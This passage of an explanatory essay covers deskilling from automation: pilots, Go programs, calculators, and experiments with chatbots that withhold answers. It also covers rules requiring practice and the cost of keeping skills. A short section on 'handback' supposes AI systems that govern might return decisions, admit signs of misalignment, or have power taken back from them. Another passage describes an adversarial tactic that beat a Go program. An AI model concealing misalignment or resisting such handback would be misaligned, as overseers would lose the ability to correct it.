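Even if the decline is real, most drivers lose little by it, because they can stop and ask for directions if the signal disappears. The pilots in the simulator did badly at a similar task, and getting lost is far more dangerous in an aircraft. Their need for the old skill may also be growing. IATA says that reports of aircraft losing satellite signals to jamming were 67% higher in 2025 than in 2023, and that reports of false signals, which can give an aircraft the wrong position, nearly tripled. Aircraft have other ways to find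 their position, so pilots still don't need to navigate by hand every day, but a skill that looked obsolete when airlines stopped practising it can become useful again.

### Chess and Go

In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Shin and colleagues (2023) later used a superhuman program to evaluate more than 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021, comparing each move's effect on the player's chance of winning with that of the program's own choice. The quality of play had changed little for decades, but after superhuman programs appeared it rose markedly, and players made more moves that nobody had tried before in the same position.

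A program scored the moves, so players could have raised their scores by memorising the moves it rated highest, and some probably did. Choi and colleagues analysed about 750,000 professional moves from around the same time and found the largest gains early in the game, where memorised sequences are most useful. But learning good moves and playing them is still an improvement at Go. Professionals also play their matches without a computer, so their unaided performance has improved, and the gains have lasted for years.

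Better play did not make every player happier. Lee retired in 2019, saying that even if he became the best human player, there was an entity he could not defeat.

For some years, teams of people and computers could beat the strongest chess programs playing alone. In 2005, two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and computers, ahead of grandmasters who had computers of their own. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, credited the amateurs' skill in directing their programs to examine the right positions.

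That advantage has since disappeared, or become too small to matter. If a program chooses a good enough move 99.9% of the time, the formula for human review implies that a partner who corrects half of its mistakes will still make its play worse if she spoils more than one in 2,000 of its good moves. In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may consult programs, and nearly all games at the highest level are now draws. Perfect play probably leads to a draw anyway, so this doesn't prove that the human partners contribute nothing, but they seldom contribute enough to win.

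Even superhuman programs can have strange weaknesses. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program. He used a tactic that another program had found, slowly surrounding a large group of the opponent's stones while making distracting moves elsewhere. A competent human player would normally have seen the danger. People who understand a task may therefore still notice failures that a machine doesn't detect, although in this case they needed another program to find the weakness.

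### Why some skills survived

| Machine | What its users wanted | If it fails | What happened to unaided skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit automation | A safe flight | People may die within minutes | Steering mostly intact, navigation and diagnosis poor |
| Calculators in class | To learn mathematics | The pupil uses paper | Mostly unharmed, with a possible loss at about age nine |
| Satellite navigation | To arrive | The driver gets lost | Possibly worse |
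| Go programs | To win without the program | The player studies a bad move | Better |

Skill seems to have survived best where people were using the machine to practise. Go professionals study with programs because they must play matches without them, and they lose if they haven't learned anything. Drivers face no such test. The doctors whose colonoscopy results fell after AI arrived were in a similar position, since they wanted to find growths rather than practise finding them. An airline that wants pilots who can fly without automation has to arrange that practice itself.

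Whether a machine can fail determines how much people are harmed by losing the skill it replaces, but has little effect on whether they lose it. Hardly anyone can use a slide rule now, and nobody suffers for it, because calculators are cheap, almost never wrong and easy to replace. Pilots' skills matter because automation sometimes fails when there is no time to get help. For the same reason, a hospital that can postpone its scans until the AI is working again would be harmed less by losing skill than one that must treat an emergency immediately.

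These are only a few cases, and they differ in other ways too. Go players chose a demanding career whose rules forbid them to use computers in matches, while most office workers face no such ban.

### How AI differs from a calculator

Suppose a pupil has to work out when a train will arrive if it leaves at 9:40, travels 210 kilometres at 84 kilometres an hour, and waits 15 minutes on the way. A calculator can divide 210 by 84, but she must still see that she needs to divide, turn 2.5 hours into two hours and 30 minutes, and add the travel time and the wait to 9:40 to get 12:25. A chatbot can read the question and do all of these steps for her.

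Margondai and colleagues make the same distinction. Earlier tools stored information or did calculations, while people still put the thoughts together. Generative AI can put the thoughts together too, and it adapts to the person using it. They see this as a reason AI might harm skills that calculators didn't, but call it a hypothesis with limited support so far. The experiments with guarded tutors suggest that the effect depends on how the AI is used, since a chatbot that only gives hints leaves the pupil about as much to do as a calculator would.

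Calculators also do one narrow job. When they took over long division, teachers could spend the time on algebra, which the machines of the day could not do. A general-purpose AI can help with the algebra too, and with the essay and the history homework, so there may be no harder task left that forces pupils to think. Similarly, a bookkeeper who stopped adding columns by hand could move on to explaining the accounts, but AI can now draft the explanation.

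AI's mistakes can also be harder to notice than a calculator's. When a calculator gives a wrong answer, someone has nearly always entered the wrong numbers, and a pupil who expects a train journey to take two or three hours will notice if the screen shows 25. A chatbot can get the reasoning wrong and still explain it fluently. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because operators overlook faults that develop quietly. By that standard, current AI is closer to the cockpit of Air France 447 than to a calculator, so its users need to keep more of the skill it replaces than calculator users do.

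## Ways of using AI without losing competence

Many people hope to rely on AI and still keep the skills that matter, as long as their software, training or employer makes them practise. Researchers can test a way of using AI by comparing people who have used it with people who have used an ordinary chatbot. It works if the first group afterwards does better than the second when neither has AI. Even then, it has little practical use if most people switch it off.

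### Telling people what they hand over

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the researchers could change how people use a chatbot without restricting it. They had 704 people in Britain practise ten fraction problems and then solve six more alone. A control group practised without AI, while everyone else had an assistant that explained how to approach each problem and gave the complete answer only on request.

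Some of them also got feedback after each problem. It described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice next time. Others got points with no cash value as a reward. A correct answer earned 10 points if they had asked for no more than guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer.

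Maier and colleagues registered three hypotheses in advance:

1. People who practised with the assistant would do worse on the unaided test than people who practised without it.
2. Feedback would reduce requests for complete answers and raise test scores.
3. The reward would do the same.

| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the answer | Unaided test score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
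| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI and reward | 15% | 58% |
| AI, feedback and reward | 10% | 64% |

The results supported only the second hypothesis. People with feedback averaged about 66% on the test and AI users without it about 60%, a difference of one problem for every three people. But the evidence is weak. Maier and colleagues used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Under the more common two-sided test, a score difference at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time if feedback had no effect.

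People with feedback did only about as well as people who had practised without AI, so feedback at best prevented a loss from using AI. The experiment didn't establish that there was such a loss, because the gap between the AI-only group and the group without AI could easily be due to chance. Perhaps having to ask for the answer was enough to protect most people. Only 39% of the AI-only group ever asked for it, whereas 61% of the AI users in Liu and colleagues' similar experiment said they had mainly wanted answers.

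Feedback seems to have worked by interrupting the habit of asking for complete answers. About as many people asked for at least one complete answer with feedback as without it, but those who had just asked for one did so again on the next problem 56% of the time with feedback, compared with 70% without it. The reward mostly made people consult the assistant less, even though they lost no points for asking for guidance. Real money might work better, since Wu and colleagues found that people asked for less help with logic puzzles when it cost them more.

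Despite the paper's title, a short session of fractions can't show whether feedback prevents deskilling.

### Making people think first

A stricter approach withholds some of the AI's abilities until people have done some work themselves. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, tested this in *Who Thinks First?* with 398 people who wrote a short essay on the four-day working week. One group could have a chatbot write text from the start. Another began with a chatbot that taught but wouldn't write, and could ask for text only once their own draft contained a position and an argument for it. Everyone then worked without AI to find errors in eight short passages.

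People who had to think first spent 28 minutes writing, compared with 23 for those with the ordinary chatbot, and reported more effort. They were not significantly more frustrated or less satisfied with their essays. Text copied from the AI made up 27% of what they submitted, compared with 47% for the chatbot group. They then checked the passages about five minutes faster than the other group, with similar accuracy, so both groups took the same time overall.

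Su and colleagues suggest that the early thinking saved effort later. But people who wrote their essays without AI also had to think for themselves, and they took 21 minutes to check the passages, almost as long as the 22 minutes taken by users of the ordinary chatbot. The extra time spent with the source material may explain more of the gain.

Another group had to wait for the writing feature, regardless of what they had written. They copied no more AI text than people who had to make an argument first, so a delay alone may produce much of the effect. However, the researchers recruited this group separately, and over a third of its members never got the feature, some because of a software fault. Nobody wrote a second essay without AI, so the study can't show whether anyone became a better writer.

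Other restrictions take more time. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people write paragraphs of 50 to 80 words with an ordinary chatbot, with six restricted versions, and alone. Writing took about three minutes with the ordinary chatbot and about six with a version that only asked questions. On average, writing with each restricted version took longer than writing without AI.

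After a distracting arithmetic task, people remembered 88% of what they had written alone, 38% of what they had written with the ordinary chatbot, and 78% of what they had written with the one that asked questions. Having to draft a reply before seeing the AI's was the least frustrating restriction, but it didn't clearly improve memory. Hiding the AI's answer after 15 seconds raised frustration about three times as much, and one participant called it "a waste of time". When the chatbot required prompts of at least 20 words, another participant padded theirs with repeated letters.

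This study was very small, and remembering a paragraph is not the same as being able to write one. But if using a restricted chatbot is slower than working alone, people who want practice may as well work alone for part of the day and use an ordinary chatbot for the rest.

What people have to think about also matters. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's plan for a piece of writing. People given the "WhatIf" exercise missed the AI's errors significantly more often than people given the "Assumptions" exercise. The study found no other clear differences between the groups in how often they missed errors.

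Giving hints before answers has the best evidence, mainly from the guarded tutor in the Turkish schools. *Beyond Access* (2026) reports a similar comparison in undergraduate statistics. On a final exam taken without help, students who had used a guided AI scored about 14 points higher than students who had used unrestricted AI or no AI. That estimate is very uncertain, and the results are also compatible with guidance slightly lowering scores. Guidance had no consistent advantage on the practice exercises, so those marks alone would not have given a teacher a reason to choose it.

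Most of these experiments tested people within an hour or so, but longer delays are feasible. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Barcaui (2025) gave 120 people a surprise test 45 days later, and those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied by traditional means. The same test would show whether feedback or a required first attempt has any lasting benefit.

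### Learning modes and staged training

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all offer learning modes that tend to ask guiding questions rather than give finished answers. There is little direct evidence on how much people learn from them in ordinary use. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* describes a British trial in which Google's tutor did well, but a human tutor checked every message. Su and colleagues used Gemini's Guided Learning mode as their teaching chatbot, but didn't test it separately from the rest of their design.

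A student who wants the answer can also leave the learning mode with a click. Maier and colleagues cite research in which students bypassed such limits when they could, and other research in which withholding answers discouraged weaker learners and made them more dependent on the system.

Training programmes can control when trainees use AI. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* describes a scheme for medical trainees that researchers led by Duke-NUS Medical School published in *Nature Medicine* in May 2026. Trainees would first learn to reason without AI, then learn how much to doubt it, and only then use it under supervision. The researchers say there is no direct evidence from medical training, and they base the scheme on learning theory and early studies from other fields.

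The middle stage has some indirect support. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who got immediate feedback and a small payment for correct answers rejected about twice as many of a chatbot's wrong answers. A medical school could do something similar with old cases in which the AI's diagnosis was wrong. But the scheme is meant to prevent never-skilling, and a doctor who completes all three stages could still lose her skills over the next twenty years.

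Some employers have similar rules. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) mentions that Shell requires early-career staff to frame a problem before they use AI, and that some institutions make people handle a minimum number of cases without AI before they get access to it. An employer could measure the effect of such a rule by introducing it in stages.

### Rules that require practice

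In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, encouraged them to have pilots fly by hand more often, both in training and on ordinary flights. Gan and Gan (2026) report in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that, three years later, government auditors found the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots stayed proficient at manual flying and was not well placed to find out how often they did it. The FAA therefore couldn't tell whether its advice had led pilots to fly by hand more often or more skilfully.

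There is some evidence that practice helps. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), whom Gan and Gan cite, tested 126 airline pilots and found that recent practice was a better predictor than total experience of how well they flew a precise approach by hand. But pilots who enjoy flying by hand may be better at it and also do it more. Gan and Gan conclude that no existing evidence isolates the effect of a change in practice on later skill.

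Binding rules at least guarantee some practice. An American airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days. A reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, and one who misses that minimum must do 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty. Operators must also pass an operating test every year.

The annual test is the better safeguard, because someone can complete the required hours and still perform badly. Rules can also require practice of the wrong skill. Three landings every 90 days would do little to maintain skill in navigation or fault-finding, which the pilots studied by Casner and colleagues struggled with far more than steering.

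### Taking decisions back

Pilots may have to take over within seconds when a machine fails, but AI systems that had been making a government's decisions might also return that role to people deliberately, which is known as *handback*. They might conclude that the handover had been a mistake, finish the limited task people had given them, or be unable to continue without increasing their capabilities beyond what they could make safe. An AI that found signs of misalignment in itself might even be honest enough to admit it and step aside. If handback is at all likely, people shouldn't dismantle their parliaments, courts and ministries.

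Keeping the institutions open may not be enough to preserve competence. Suppose an AI proposes three flood-defence plans to a city every year, and the city's engineers compare them and choose one. After ten years, the engineers have had plenty of practice comparing plans, but none of them has had to devise one, decide what to build first, or commit money with a storm days away.

The objection is that reviewing options gives people practice at judging solutions but not at producing them. Their judgement may also fade over time if people can judge difficult work only because they once did similar work themselves. Nobody would notice the decline, because the engineers' comments would still sound expert and the AI's good plans would keep the city from flooding. Keeping engineers in practice would also seem more wasteful the better the AI performed.

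This is mostly convincing, but people can sometimes judge work they can't do themselves, as a restaurant critic who can't cook does. Reviewing may even teach people to produce better work, since the senior patent lawyers in Autor and colleagues' trial did better without AI after three months of working with its drafts. However, they already had years of experience, and three months is much shorter than ten years.

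How much skill people need also depends on how decisions return to them. An aligned AI that returned decisions by choice could spend years training people first. If the AI broke down, or people had to take power back from it, they would have no such help. The city should find out in advance whether its engineers could cope. Once a year, it could have two of them draw up a plan before they see the AI's, and ask outside engineers to assess their plan. The plan would need to be good enough to prevent a flood, even if it was worse than the AI's.

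### Which skills to keep

Nobody can stay in practice at everything, so people have to compare the cost of practice with what that practice would save if the AI failed. For example, a hypothetical hospital has ten radiologists who read emergency scans with AI. To stay in practice, each needs to read scans without AI for four hours a month. At $150 an hour, that costs $72,000 a year.

Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that the AI will be unavailable for a week. In that week the hospital takes 1,000 scans, of which 100 show something dangerous. Radiologists who have kept in practice miss 10 of these, and those who are out of practice miss 25. If each miss does $100,000 of harm, practice saves $1.5 million in a year with a failure, or $150,000 a year on average. Practice is therefore worth paying for, and would be at any chance of failure above 4.8% a year.

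| Assumption | Average yearly saving | Worth $72,000? |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $150,000 | Yes |
| Chance of failure falls to 2% | $30,000 | No |
| Hospital can send 80% of these patients elsewhere | $30,000 | No |
| Practice also helps catch one dangerous AI error a year | $250,000 | Yes |

The last row may matter most, because an AI can make mistakes without breaking down. But it is also the least certain, since reviewers often fail to improve on a good AI. A backup system from another company might be cheaper than practice, as long as the two systems didn't fail together.

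By this reasoning, a radiologist should stay able to recognise bleeding in the brain, because there is no time to wait for help, but can safely get slower at typing reports.

Gan and Gan show how a better AI can leave an organisation less prepared for the AI's failure. In one of their examples, an automated checker and its human reviewers together detect 86.8% of errors, and the organisation keeps its staff in practice. With a better checker, they detect 99.3%, so the organisation stops paying for routine practice. When the checker first fails, the practised staff detect 75.0% of errors and the unpractised staff detect 21.5%. The unpractised staff can detect 50.6% if they flag more work as suspicious, which raises false alarms from 5% to 20%.

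An organisation also can't wait for a failure before retraining people. If people lose 10% of their skill each month and new training takes effect only in the fourth month, they need to start with about 37% more skill than the job requires, since 1.37 × 0.9³ is about 1.

How much practice is enough remains unclear. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) describes a simulation in which doing one task in five without AI nearly doubled people's long-run ability, and doing two in five more than tripled it. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reuses a model by Caosun and Aral in which long-run skill is proportional to the share of work people do without AI. Neither result was measured in real people, and the pilots who steered well after little practice suggest that the amount needed varies between skills. The hospital would do better to test its radiologists on old scans every few months and adjust their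 hours of practice without AI to match the results.

### Who pays for the practice

The calculation for the hospital included all the harm to patients. If the hospital itself bears only 30% of that harm, practice saves it an average of $45,000 a year but costs $72,000. It will therefore cancel the practice, even though patients lose more than the hospital saves. With these numbers, the hospital has a financial reason to continue only if it bears at least 48% of the harm.

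This problem is worse when a skill's benefits take years to arrive. *The Capability Transfer* assumes that a manager whose bosses judge her over three years discounts future benefits by 33% a year, while a worker discounts them by 10%. On those figures, a skill worth $100 in five years is worth about $19 to the manager today and $61 to the worker. The worker therefore has more reason to practise, but the manager usually decides what the worker spends time on.

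The economist Gary Becker argued that firms won't pay for general skills, because a trained worker can take them to a competitor. Singh and colleagues find in their model that firms can instead offer practice to attract staff, if workers care enough about what a job will teach them. But those firms concentrate on workers who are already nearly as good as the AI, so beginners may still miss out.

Chatbot companies have a similar problem, because a company that made its public chatbot take more effort to use could lose its users to a rival. In Wharton Human-AI Research's *Are We Being Deskilled by AI?* (2026), the marketing professor Shiri Melumad says that firms could very easily make this change to their in-house AI tools, and she may be right. Chatbot users are more likely to accept feedback of the kind that Maier and colleagues tested, because it withholds nothing from them. But a company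 that earns more when people use its chatbot more has little reason to tell them they are relying on it too much.

A rule that applies to every firm removes the fear of being undercut. Every American nuclear plant must keep its operators in practice, so none can save money by stopping. The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign competent people to oversee them, but Gan and Gan point out that it doesn't specify how they should stay competent once AI does the routine work. Regulators could require regular tests without AI and publish the results so that patients and insurers could see which hospitals' staff had kept their skills.

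Employers can also encourage people to practise working without AI. The research firm Gartner predicts that half of organisations worldwide will require "AI-free" skills assessments, according to The Next Web. Someone who expects such a test at her next job interview has a reason to keep solving some problems herself, but only for the skills that employers test. Shared knowledge would still suffer, because most of the benefit of adding to it goes to other people.
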